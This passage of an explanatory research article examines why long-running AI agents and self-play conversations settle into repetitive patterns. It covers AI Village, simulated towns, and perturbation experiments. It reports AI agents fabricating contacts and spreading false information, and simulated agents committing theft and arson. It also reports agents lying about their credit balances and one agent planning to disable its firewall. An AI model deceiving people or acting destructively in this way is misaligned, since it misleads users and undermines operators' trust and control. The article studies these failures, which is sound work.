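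The two reports are probably not independent, since they likely share at least some agents. An agent in the *Safety Report* writes on behalf of "Vendings and Stuff", the name Claudius chose for its business.

#### How much the humans did

Andon Labs' staff and friendly customers reminded agents of their profit goal, which helped keep them on track. In one deployment, an agent sold everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1 during a "happy hour". After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated that goods costing about $493,000 had brought in $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled orders.

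Other customers tried to make the agents misbehave, often several times a day. One got an agent to put trust and business scores in every message, and Anthropic employees persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji or sign-off. To an observer, a requested sign-off looks just like "Stay in the manifest", so telling whether an agent's catchphrase came from its own text requires finding where the phrase first appeared.

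Anthropic eventually stopped the chief executive's overnight rambling with more forceful prompts. Better prompts also reduced the unwise discounts, but employees were tiring of asking for deals by then. The models, tools, prompts and customers were all changing, so it isn't possible to tell from the record how much each contributed.

### Fourteen hundred hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The longest-running case of a recurring fixation comes from the AI Village, where agents from competing companies have worked side by side since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, an internet connection and a lasting memory, and they all share a group chat. The organizers set a new goal every few weeks, such as raising money for charity. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27 agents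 running for eight hours a day.

AI Village's review of 2025 covers 19 models and 16 goals. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 repeatedly abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. o3 also invented a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents treated it as real and lost more than eight hours as a result. The organizers later removed o3 because it kept spreading false information.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble clicking the right buttons. It mistook its errors for software bugs and recorded them as bugs in its memory, which led it to blame later misclicks on the software too. For two weeks it believed it was trapped, and it published a plea for help. The organizers repaired its computer and talked with it until it seemed better.

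But a similar belief returned in 2026. After more than 1,427 hours in the Village, Gemini wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" claiming "irrefutable proof" of an intelligent adversary in its system. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the organizers asked the other agents to help this time.

Several agents told Gemini that the adversary was imaginary. Gemini planned to dismantle its firewall and run an outdated network tool, but the others urged it not to. It followed their advice and found that everything worked. This took nine minutes, and the correction was still in its memory a week later.

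A week is a short test, because the belief had already come back after the first repair. Gemini also still had the underlying problem of misclicking, though it now blamed everything on bugs instead of an enemy. The intervention changed how Gemini spent its time, since it accepted goals again, but it was no better at achieving them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed in a loop even after identifying it. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile page with a summary by Claude Sonnet 5.5, describes hundreds of nearly identical messages in which Gemini, while blocked, announced that it would wait. In one message, Gemini wrote that it was in a loop and that only acting could end it, then finished with "I will wait."

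A fixation can start in an agent's memory, as it did with Gemini 3.1, a newer Gemini model. It noticed that the agents were repeating themselves on a social network for agents, and made a note of threads to avoid. According to AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised*, the note was harmless until the agent compressed its memory. In the compressed version, the agent warned that these threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation", and it devoted part of its memory to a long list of them.

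AI Village reports clear progress over 2025. GPT-5.2 did not drift into working on spreadsheets as o3 had, and Gemini 3 Pro persisted through setbacks without distress. The newer models were more capable, but they had also joined later, so complaints had less time to build up. The organizers acknowledge that with one copy of each model and one memory, they can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model itself or from its history. They ask whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also come to expect bugs.

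The organizers reran one goal, a contest to play as many games as possible, without shared information. Each agent stayed with the first game it had found, whereas agents in the original run, which had a group chat, copied each other's choices and scored higher. So these agents seem to settle on an early choice by default, but information from other agents can lead them to change it.

### Five towns with the same rules

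*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers ran five versions of a simulated town that differed only in the model behind the agents. Each version had ten agents and ran for 15 days, with more than 40 locations, over 120 tools, and live weather and news. The agents had diaries, wrote laws and voted on them, and needed energy to survive.

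Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, gives the number of crimes, which here means successful punches, thefts and arson:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |

In the Claude town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. The GPT-5-mini agents barely harmed each other, but they failed to do what they needed to survive.

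Akkil and colleagues call these outcomes attractor states and write that the towns cluster at a few distinct attractors, but they gave the five towns five different labels, which doesn't support the clustering. Extinction is a special case because the rules alone make it permanent. Only agents can vote to create new agents, so an empty town stays empty whatever model it used. The model may still affect how quickly a town becomes empty.

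The researchers ran each version several times and saw the same broad behavior, which is the best evidence that the outcomes are stable. However, they don't report how many runs they did or the results of the other runs. Even if they did five runs and all five matched, for example, that would still be compatible with a true rate of that behavior as low as 48%.

#### What the mixed town shows about influence

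Emergence AI's paper reports three violations in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, all by one of the two Claude agents. Emergence AI concludes that peaceful Claude agents learned coercion and theft from their neighbors, but three violations by one agent are weak evidence for that.

The change in Grok is larger. In the all-Grok town, 4.6% of the agents' actions were violations, compared with 0.4% in the mixed town. Calmer neighbors may have restrained the Grok agents, as Akkil and colleagues suggest, or the ten Grok agents in the all-Grok town may have provoked each other. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations.

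Agents running the same model differed even more. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents, while the third committed three. All three lived in the same town under the same rules for up to 15 days. Their roles and experiences, or chance, must have made a large difference, which a single result for Gemini would have hidden.

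The crime count in the mixed town rose steeply and then leveled off. The paper suggests that the behavior reached saturation or that the population developed some restraint. Emergence AI's post gives a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents died. Mira was one of them, and cast the deciding vote on its own removal. Violence can end because the violent agents are gone, and this can be mistaken for a transition to peaceful behavior.

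How stable a town appears also depends on what one counts. The Claude town had no crimes, but it had more confirmed deception than any other. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed that it had some. All ten Claude agents also talked for the full 15 days, so they had more opportunities to lie than the Grok agents had in four days.

### Counting from a single history

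AI Village calls its events existence proofs, and the term fits most of these cases. They show that an agent can spend months repeating a weather report or abandon a goal for a spreadsheet, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. If a model runs only one station and it gets stuck, the true rate at which that model's stations get stuck could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

Selective reporting makes the rates look higher still, because operators write more about memorable episodes than about months of adequate shopkeeping. Gemini 2.5 Pro has sent 43,181 messages in the Village, and the published accounts quote a tiny fraction of them. Without a count, we can't tell whether most of the rest are ordinary work or whether loops are more common than those accounts suggest.

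Some of the radio results avoid this problem because they are counts. The finding that one template filled about 99% of the commentary doesn't depend on chosen examples. Daily counts of a phrase can show when it became common, and could have triggered an alert within days. But Andon Labs chose which phrase to count after seeing the broadcasts, so the counts are better evidence about that phrase than about the station's habits in general.

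Comparing deployments can partly make up for the lack of repeated runs. Gemini 3 Flash ran both the radio station and one of the towns. On air, it settled into corporate jargon and a rigid daily template. In the town, its agents built elaborate shared stories with little basis in the simulated world, and kept setting fire to buildings. The setting matters a great deal, even if some common tendency lies behind both patterns. A model that gets stuck in one job may not get stuck in another, or may get stuck in a very different pattern.

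Researchers can check some of this evidence because the Village's organizers have released the data from more than 1,427 hours of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Akkil and colleagues have released the logs of their representative runs. Researchers could use the Village data to count how often Gemini's complaints about its computer followed a real fault and how often they followed an earlier complaint.

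## Why a pattern of behavior reinforces itself

If Gemini's complaints about its computer mostly followed earlier complaints, then something in the agent's own output was making the next complaint more likely. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, which differ in what carries the pattern from one step to the next. The carrier could be exact wording, recorded mistakes, a slight bias in the model, a file of notes or the outside world. Removing one of these does little to end the pattern if another still carries it.

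### Copying

In the simplest mechanism, repeating a phrase makes the model more likely to repeat it again. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a 750-million-parameter model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recorded the probability of each token. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. With more copies, the probability almost always kept rising until it leveled off. It rose fastest for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability, and models tend to assign high probability to text they have just written.

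*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit that partly explains why a pattern of behavior reinforces itself. The circuit has two attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens a model draws on. The first head labels each token with the token before it. The second, called an induction head, finds a label that matches the current token and raises the probability of the token carrying that label. If B followed A earlier in the text, B becomes more likely after the next A. This helps a model keep names consistent and learn from examples in a prompt. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B clearly behave as induction heads.

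Components other than induction heads also contribute to repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes "repetition neurons" that amplify the copying signal in later layers. But *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found these neurons and induction heads in similar layers in only one of three models, so the link between them is probably weaker than the survey implies.

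Copying seems to better explain why a loop continues than why it starts. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took the most probable next token. The model began repeating itself in 82% of cases. They compared these natural loops with identical ones they induced by showing the model a phrase twice. In the natural loops, the model's confidence was high from the first pass, but two of the main copying heads reached full strength only at the second repetition. Something else had therefore started the loops, and copying may then have kept them going.

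Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found a similar split between reaching a state and staying in it. The experiment showed each model only its last two tokens and always took the most probable next one. Pythia and GPT-Neo learned from the same collection of text, and for most of the sizes tested, both most often arrived at a line break. Pythia then produced line breaks forever, whereas GPT-Neo nearly always moved on. The training text may therefore determine where a loop leads, while something about the network determines whether it holds. (An agent sees far more than two tokens, and in a related experiment a prompt of just nine tokens could change the result.)

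The most direct test of copying used models that speak and listen at the same time. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) inserted the word "purple" into the recent output of two such models, neither of which had used the word before. The more often they inserted it, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

### Why reasoning models loop

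Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, looked for what starts a loop. They tested open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, on problems from a US high-school math contest. When the software always took the most probable token, OpenThinker3 1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate. The small model also looped more often on the hardest problems (51%) than on the easiest (13%).

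Pipis and colleagues propose that one cause is that going back is easier to learn than going forward. Suppose the training examples for a maze move toward the goal 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time, but the model hasn't learned which of five paths leads to the goal. It spreads the 70% evenly over the five paths, giving each 14%. Returning to the start then has the highest probability, so a model that always takes the most probable action goes back every time, even though its training examples mostly moved toward the goal. A small network they trained on such mazes reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

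In another version, all five paths were equally good, but the network developed slight favorites and kept them. Between consecutive visits to the junction, its first choice stayed the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time. Self-reinforcement could explain the first figure, since the network can read its earlier choice, but probably not the second, since the software never acted on a second choice. Some patterns persist because the model has a fixed preference and would choose the same thing again without reading what it did before.

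Reading the loop also makes the network more likely to continue it. Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with one that only went back and forth between the start and the junction. After this change, the network's probability of turning back rose toward 1 as a loop continued. Bayes' rule shows how quickly this could happen. An ordinary example makes one round trip with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, whereas a looping example always makes it. After three round trips in a row, an ideal predictor would give a 10% chance that it is reading a looping example, and after five it would give 71%. It is then reasonable for a text predictor to predict that the loop will continue.

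A model can start repeating ideas before it repeats exact wording. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems that tend to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter model began repeating the same few ideas in new words before it repeated any sentence exactly. This usually happened when the model was stuck and began many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Once the exact loop began, the model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero. The model then attended mostly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens, which by then contained little besides the loop.

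Larger commercial models looped much less often on these problems. The worst small model looped on 62% of them, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose loops were nearly all strings of digits. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent hundreds of near-identical messages in the AI Village, so a model that rarely loops within a single answer can still loop over many steps as an agent.

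### Conditioning on one's own errors

An agent's history also shows how well it has been doing. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a record of mistakes leads to more mistakes, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The researchers gave models a list that assigned a number to each of 100 words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves to control what share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

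Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Smaller models lost some accuracy from the length of the history alone. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as errors increased. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every previous answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers rather than plausible continuations of a text. Another is that the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so they reason afresh at each turn.

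Adding numbers is very different from running a shop, but Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of those on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store. These estimates are loose because an agent that fails repeatedly may just have a hard task.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, separated the two explanations in ALFWorld. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of runs where failed actions and error messages made up at least 40% of the text. To measure how much of this gap the text itself caused, the researchers paused runs and inserted failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house into some copies, and neutral text of the same length into others.

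Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8 to 9 points, but three neutral turns alone lowered it by almost 6. Across all the settings, the errors themselves accounted for a drop of 1.9 to 3.8 points. This confirms that self-conditioning happens in an agent task, but its effect is far smaller than the total drop. A long run could accumulate many more than three failures, and nobody knows yet whether their effect keeps adding up.

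### Small leanings that grow

A slight leaning in the model could explain why a conversation with no set subject drifts toward one particular mood, if each reply exaggerates that leaning a little. Copying and self-conditioning don't explain why the drift is toward that mood.

Suppose that spiritual themes make up 1% of the first message, and every reply contains 10% more of them than the message before. After 30 turns, they make up about 17% of the message (1% × 1.1^30). After 50 turns the same rule gives 117%, which is impossible, so the growth has to slow down. A more realistic rule is that the ratio of spiritual to other content grows by 10% per turn. The share then follows an S-shaped curve, reaching 15% after 30 turns, 54% after 50 and 95% after 80.

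Text from outside can stop the growth much earlier. If a user's questions remove 10% of the theme at every turn, the net factor is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the leaning falls to 74% of its original strength after 30 turns. The same model could therefore end up repeating mantras when it talks to itself but not when it helps someone with a spreadsheet.

In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, people asked ChatGPT to reproduce its own latest image hundreds of times, and the figures gradually turned into caricatures of Black people. The essay suggests that the model has a slight bias toward adding diversity, which is too small to notice in a single image but builds up as each image is copied from the last.

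But the pictures could also result from a constant bias, where each copy adds the same small amount regardless of how much is already there. Such a bias accumulates without reinforcing itself. Experimenters could distinguish the two by putting different amounts of a theme into otherwise identical transcripts and measuring how much the next reply adds. If the pattern reinforces itself, the reply should add more of the theme when the transcript already contains more of it.

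### Notes and summaries

A pattern that exists only in the transcript should fade when the relevant text drops out of the context window, unless the agent has repeated the pattern by then. An agent's memory policy, the rule for what it keeps, drops or rewrites between steps, can allow the pattern to last beyond that point.

Summaries can strengthen a pattern. Suppose a suspicion about a broken tool takes up 300 tokens of a 30,000-token transcript, or 1%. If the agent compresses the transcript to 1,000 tokens and uses 50 of them for the suspicion, its share rises to 5%. The summary may also keep the conclusion and lose the evidence. If it records only that "the interface is broken" and not that "two clicks missed the button", the agent can't later check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes about bugs in the AI Village had this problem.

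*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same failure with other stored material, such as intermediate tables, plans and partly edited code. Later steps reuse these as if they were correct, so the final result can be entirely consistent and still wrong. Agents tend to patch the latest symptom without checking the original assumption.

Whether a self-written memory does harm seems to depend on what is already in it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), such a memory was helpful or neutral for four of five models when the initial contamination was 10%. At 90%, it made one model worse and gave no clear result for the other four. The models differed too much for a sample of five to establish a general rule.

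If the pattern persists through the agent's notes, a fresh copy of the agent should resume it as soon as it reads them. Persistent notes can also help the operator, as with the correction that stayed in Gemini's memory.

### Surroundings that return the agent's own output

Clearing the notes may not be enough either. An agent might invent a term, publish ten web pages about it, and later search for the term to see what others have written. Since nobody else uses the term, the results would all be the agent's own pages, but they would look like ten sources that agree. The effect should be strongest for the most unusual terms, because a search for a common word mostly returns other people's writing. Other agents can also make an invention look confirmed, as they did when they treated o3's invented list of contacts as real.

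In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an agent's history disagrees with its surroundings. They saved 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over from there. The new agent got 66% of the next entries right when given a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when given an empty note. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the right value had been entered, while the grid still held the wrong one, the score fell from 50% to 44%.

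Both edits showed the agent the right value, so a model that only copied what it saw should have benefited from either. The false history may have hurt because it made the work look finished, though the edits also differed in other ways, such as whether the information came from a user. Mismatches between the record and the grid also arise without tampering. The original agents declared the job done in 1,074 episodes, and in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that their own record listed as successfully set.

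Deleting failed actions from the history helped in the ALFWorld experiment, but those actions had changed nothing, so the agent lost no information it needed. When an error has changed something outside the agent, the history may be the only explanation of what the agent will find there.

### What explains the bliss state and other endings

These mechanisms could sustain almost any pattern, so they don't explain why copies of Claude Opus 4 ended up discussing cosmic unity and copies of GPT-5.2 ended up writing checklists. People have offered four main explanations, mostly with the Claude case in mind.

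#### Amplified friendliness

According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and curious, and the character that best fits those traits is "kind of a hippie". A hippie has a slight tendency to bring up consciousness, and this tendency compounds when Claude talks to itself. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish largely accept this explanation. Bowman says that conversations on other subjects also reached a natural stopping point, then turned to gratitude and then to bliss.

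Bowman also tried to steer the conversations away from the bliss state, using prompts modeled on a genre of online Claude transcripts full of prophecy and computer-terminal imagery. Almost none of that material appeared in the conversations, and they still often reached the bliss state, so the tendency toward it was apparently stronger than the influence of the opening prompts.

Fish suggests that Claude may have many such leanings, and that this one is just "subtly stronger" than the rest. That is hard to believe for conversations of 30 turns. If two leanings start equal and one grows by 10% per turn and the other by 12%, the second is only 1.7 times as large after 30 turns. For one leaning to dominate nearly every conversation, it needs a clear advantage in either its starting strength or its growth rate.

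Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other, the conversation should become more and more manic, yet it winds down into silence. Fish agreed that the changes of phase are puzzling. Several quantities may change at once, and some of them, such as message length, may shrink. If each reply is 20% shorter than the last, a 500-word message shrinks to about 6 words after 20 turns. Bowman's description of a "gradual ramping down" fits this explanation, but testing it would require measuring the message lengths.

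Friendliness may not be the quantity that grows. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post that compares several explanations, lists simplicity, self-reference, confidence and being hard to contradict as alternatives. A sentence like "everything is one" has most of these qualities. In Ko and Geiping's debates, agreement rose and hedging dropped, which is consistent with two of these alternatives.

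#### A return to earlier behavior

Before a company trains a model to act as an assistant, the model will continue any kind of text in any voice. A conversation between two AI systems soon stops resembling the examples from assistant training, so the model might return to this earlier behavior. If so, a copy of the model saved before assistant training should bring the same transcript to a similar ending. Conversations between different assistants trained from the same original model should also end similarly.

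The evidence counts against the second prediction. The OLMo checkpoints all descend from the same original model, yet their endings changed from one training stage to the next. GPT-5.2's endless protocols also look like an assistant's habits taken to an extreme rather than lost. The idea fits the very last phase better, since exact repetition is common in models without assistant training, such as Pythia. Researchers could test the idea during self-play by tracking the model's activations along the Assistant Axis, which measures how assistant-like its current persona is.

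#### A fall toward predictable text

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. On this account, each turn lowers the entropy of the next, until nothing remains to say and the conversation naturally ends in silence. Paraphrasing loops show this rise in predictability. Wang and colleagues found that over successive rounds, models became more certain of their next paraphrase and their alternative candidates became more alike. When several models took turns, the texts also became more predictable, as measured by Llama 3 8B.

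The fall in entropy doesn't follow from the fact that training minimizes prediction error, though supporters sometimes argue that it does. A model that predicted human writing perfectly, sampled at a temperature of 1, would write text as varied as human writing. Something else has to lower the entropy, such as copying or a low temperature. The account also can't predict which ending a model will reach, because a checklist, a weather report and a blank message are all predictable once they have repeated often enough.

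Measuring the entropy at each turn of a self-play conversation would be useful. If entropy falls steadily from the first philosophical exchange onward, the visible phases may be parts of one gradual process. If it falls only once the emoji start repeating, low entropy is a result of settling into the pattern and can't be its cause. Anthropic's published counts of words and emoji aren't enough to tell which happens.

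In much longer runs, silence can have a technical cause. The two speech models that Kim and colleagues examined most closely keep only the last four minutes in memory. Both went silent and later produced gibberish. Lengthening the memory delayed these failures, and keeping the first memory entry prevented the gibberish in every test. Thirty turns of text probably fit in Claude's context window, so a memory limit is unlikely to explain the bliss state, but it is worth ruling out for an agent that has run for weeks.

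#### A real preference

Another possible explanation in the forum post is that the models want to be in this state. With no user to help, they might turn to whatever best satisfies their remaining preferences. One commenter considered this almost proven because Claude called the transcripts joyous when Anthropic showed them to it, and said such exchanges should continue.

The post's author replied that describing a state as joyous is different from steering toward it, and that Claude would probably describe many other states the same way. Claude's choices between tasks seem to favor useful work, such as designing a cheap water filter, so a pair of copies following those preferences might be expected to do that. Most relevantly, copies that were free to leave did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase, which is evidence against a strong preference for bliss. A trained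 habit of ending conversations politely could still have overridden a weak one. A better test would make the state harder to reach or block the usual route through gratitude, since a model with a preference for the state should then find another way to reach it.

#### An experiment that would separate them

Amplification fits the most observations so far, partly because it is flexible enough to fit many different ones, but it can be tested. Experimenters could save a self-play conversation at turn 10, have another model rewrite it with the same content but half the warmth, and continue many copies of both versions. If warmth grows by 10% per turn, the rewritten conversations should reach the bliss phase about seven turns later than the originals, because 1.1^7 is roughly 2. If the models are instead steering toward bliss, the rewritten conversations should make up most of that delay. If a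 rewrite that keeps the warmth but removes the talk of consciousness causes the same delay, warmth is probably not what is growing.

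## How much it takes to move a settled run

In the toy equation, the push needed to leave a basin was a distance between two numbers. Text has no such scale, so Kaplanski measured the push in tokens. The experiment inserted passages of 5 to 3,000 tokens into loops that had run for 15 steps, then checked where each loop ended up.

### The experiment

In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini had to continue a text naturally for 30 steps at a temperature of 0.8. Each step added about 600 characters to the transcript, and the model received only the last 12,000. At step 15, an inserted passage replaced the model's output.

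The passage came from a late step of another run of the same loop, one that had started from a different family of prompts. Kaplanski calls these passages "adversarial", but they were plausible writing that contained no instructions and no attack. For comparison, other runs received an off-topic paragraph or a string of random English words.

Kaplanski located each run by embedding the last 4,000 characters of its transcript (six to seven outputs) and sorting these windows into 12 clusters. The clusters in this loop differed mainly in register (for example, sentimental narrative, policy exposition or technical tutorial), so a run that "moved" may have changed from a story to instructions.

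### What counts as being moved

Each disturbed run had an undisturbed twin with the same start. These are the results for 200 runs that received 400 tokens:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different ending | The run ends in a different cluster from its twin | 67% |
| Net effect | The rate of different endings minus the stochastic floor | 32 points |
| Lasting departure | The run changes cluster at the insertion and ends outside its old cluster | about 36% |
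| Lasting stay | The run changes cluster at the insertion and ends in the cluster it had just entered | 16% |

The stochastic floor was 34.7%, so more than a third of the disturbed runs would have ended differently from their twins even without any effect from the passage. Subtracting that from 67% leaves the 32 points.

The 32-point net effect may understate the share of runs that the passage redirected. If the passage changed the ending of a share f of the runs, and the others still differed from their twins 34.7% of the time, then 0.67 = f + (1 − f) × 0.347, so f is about 0.49. Kaplanski's threshold for the net effect is 50 points, but with this 34.7% floor, even a passage that redirected every run would score only 65.

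The 36% figure for lasting departure doesn't match Kaplanski's own counts, which give 28%. Of the 200 runs, 69 changed cluster at the insertion. Of these, 32 ended in the new cluster, 24 ended in some third cluster, and 13 returned to the old one, which makes 56 lasting departures. The figure can't be 36% with the same clusters, because only 34.5% of the runs changed cluster.

The result for lasting stay depends heavily on the clustering. It was 10% with four clusters instead of 12, and 39.5% with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. In a larger set of undisturbed runs, that method found only two clusters in this loop, so some of the moves between the 12 clusters may have been within one large basin.

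#### The 40-token figure

Half of the runs ended differently from their twins at a dose of about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences. Most of that half reflects the baseline rate at which twins end differently anyway, so the figure makes the barrier look lower than it is. At 50 tokens, only 7% of runs met the test for a lasting stay.

The 40-token figure is also a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 242. The prompts came from only five families, which seem to respond quite differently. In a smaller experiment with ten runs per point, the rate for philosophical prompts rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200, then fell to 50% at 400. For emotional prompts, it never exceeded 40%.

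The passage's content mattered more than its length. In another small experiment, passages from other runs produced different endings 54% of the time, compared with 24% for off-topic paragraphs and 18% for random words. The two lower rates are below the 35% floor. The floor was probably lower in that experiment, since random words are unlikely to make a run agree with its twin more often than usual. The floor therefore needs to be measured separately in each experiment.

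### Does forgetting protect a run?

Kaplanski repeated the experiment with the full transcript visible to the model and extended it to larger doses:

| Tokens inserted | Changed cluster at insertion | Lasting departure | Lasting stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
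| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The share of runs that depart lastingly from their pattern passes 50% when the passage is about 400 tokens long and levels off at 75–80% from 1,500 tokens. Kaplanski concludes that the memory policy determines whether a disturbance lasts. On this account, the 12,000-character limit removes the passage from the model's context within 10 to 15 steps, and the run then drifts back to its old pattern. If the context holds the whole history, the passage keeps influencing each new step.

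The idea is sensible, since a passage that has left the context can affect the run only through what the model wrote while the passage was visible. But Kaplanski's own numbers don't support it at 400 tokens. A 400-token passage has about 1,600 characters, and the model writes about 8,400 more in the 14 steps that follow. The total is about 10,000, so the model can still see the whole passage when the run ends. The limit does remove most of the text from before the insertion, but that should, if anything, weaken the old pattern.

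The difference between the two experiments also appears too early for the limit to have caused it. At the insertion, 34.5% of runs with the limit changed cluster, compared with 68% of runs without the limit. No transcript had lost any text by then, so the runs had received identical treatment. With 200 runs in each group, the gap is too large to be chance. The most likely cause is that the two experiments used different sets of clusters.

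Among the runs that changed cluster, 81% ended outside their old cluster with the limit and 78% without it. So at this dose, there is no sign that forgetting helped displaced runs return. The runs with the limit only cover doses up to 400 tokens, so there is no matching figure for the 75–80% at higher doses.

Those higher figures probably also include some ordinary drift. A passage of 1,500 tokens is longer than the 4,000 characters that Kaplanski embeds, so the measurement at the insertion covers only the passage. Nearly every run then counts as having changed cluster, including runs that would have left their old cluster without the insertion.

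A fair test would put both groups into one set of clusters. It would also run for longer, because at 600 characters per step, a passage takes about 20 steps to leave a 12,000-character window. Until someone runs such a test, the experiment by Jaca and colleagues with limited attention windows is better evidence that forgetting can protect a run.

#### The dip at high doses

The share of runs that stayed in the new state fell from 51% with a 1,500-token push to 32% with a 2,000-token push, then rose to 41% with a larger one. If this dip were real, a medium-sized push would be less effective than either a smaller or a larger one.

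One possible cause was that passages this long joined outputs from several different runs. But when Kaplanski repeated a single output to the same length, the dip was still there. (Lasting departure did fall, to 54–58%, so a varied passage seems to be harder to recover from than a repetitive one.)

The timing of the measurement explained more of the dip. Since the window at the insertion contains only the passage, the "new cluster" recorded there is the passage's own cluster. Recording the new cluster three steps later reduced the dip from 14 points to 6.5. Keeping the original timing but continuing the runs for another 50 steps reduced it to about 4, with an interval that includes zero. Kaplanski designed these checks after seeing the dip and had about 100 runs per dose, so a small dip could remain, but there is little reason to believe in a large one.

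### Loops that overwrite their text

Rewriting loops looked extremely fragile at first. An off-topic paragraph or a string of random words changed the ending of every paraphrase run.

The newest text is the loop's entire state, so replacing it with another passage amounts to starting a new run from that passage. Wang and colleagues had already found that different starting texts lead to different cycles, so one should expect a different ending whether or not the old state was stable.

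Kaplanski therefore added a variant in which the model saw the passage for one step, but only the model's own output carried over to the next. The table gives the share of runs with different endings, for 50 runs per condition:

| Loop | Tokens | Passage written into the state | Passage shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, growing transcript | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Continue, growing transcript | 200 | 70% | 36% |
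| Paraphrase, text overwritten | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, text overwritten | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate, text overwritten | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarize and negate, text overwritten | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility disappears when the passage can't become the state. This is the study's strongest evidence that the memory policy matters, and it doesn't depend on the questionable comparison between clusters. The result is relevant to any agent that periodically replaces its transcript with a summary, because hostile text that gets into the summary may displace its earlier contents.

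In the loop with a growing transcript, showing a passage once had no clear effect, since the rates stayed close to the 35% floor. The rates for the overwriting loops are lower still, but without a separate floor for those loops, it is unclear how much of each rate is due to chance.

An agent may see the same text many times, for example in a file it keeps reopening. If one look moved 5% of runs, ten independent looks would move about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), even if earlier looks didn't make later ones more effective. Kaplanski proposes testing whether repeated exposure moves more runs than this formula predicts.

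#### Conversations

Kaplanski also disturbed conversations between a curious user and a helpful assistant, both played by the model. Five tokens of off-topic text led to different endings in 62% of runs, and 400 tokens did so in 58%. Kaplanski concludes that conversations are easy to redirect, but if the off-topic text were causing the different endings, the longer passage should have had a larger effect. The similar rates could instead arise because two undisturbed conversations end differently about 60% of the time.

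Later insertions had less effect on conversations: 78% ended differently after an insertion at step 15, compared with 52% after one at step 25. This could mean that a conversation settles more firmly as it goes on, or just that the later insertion had fewer steps left to affect.

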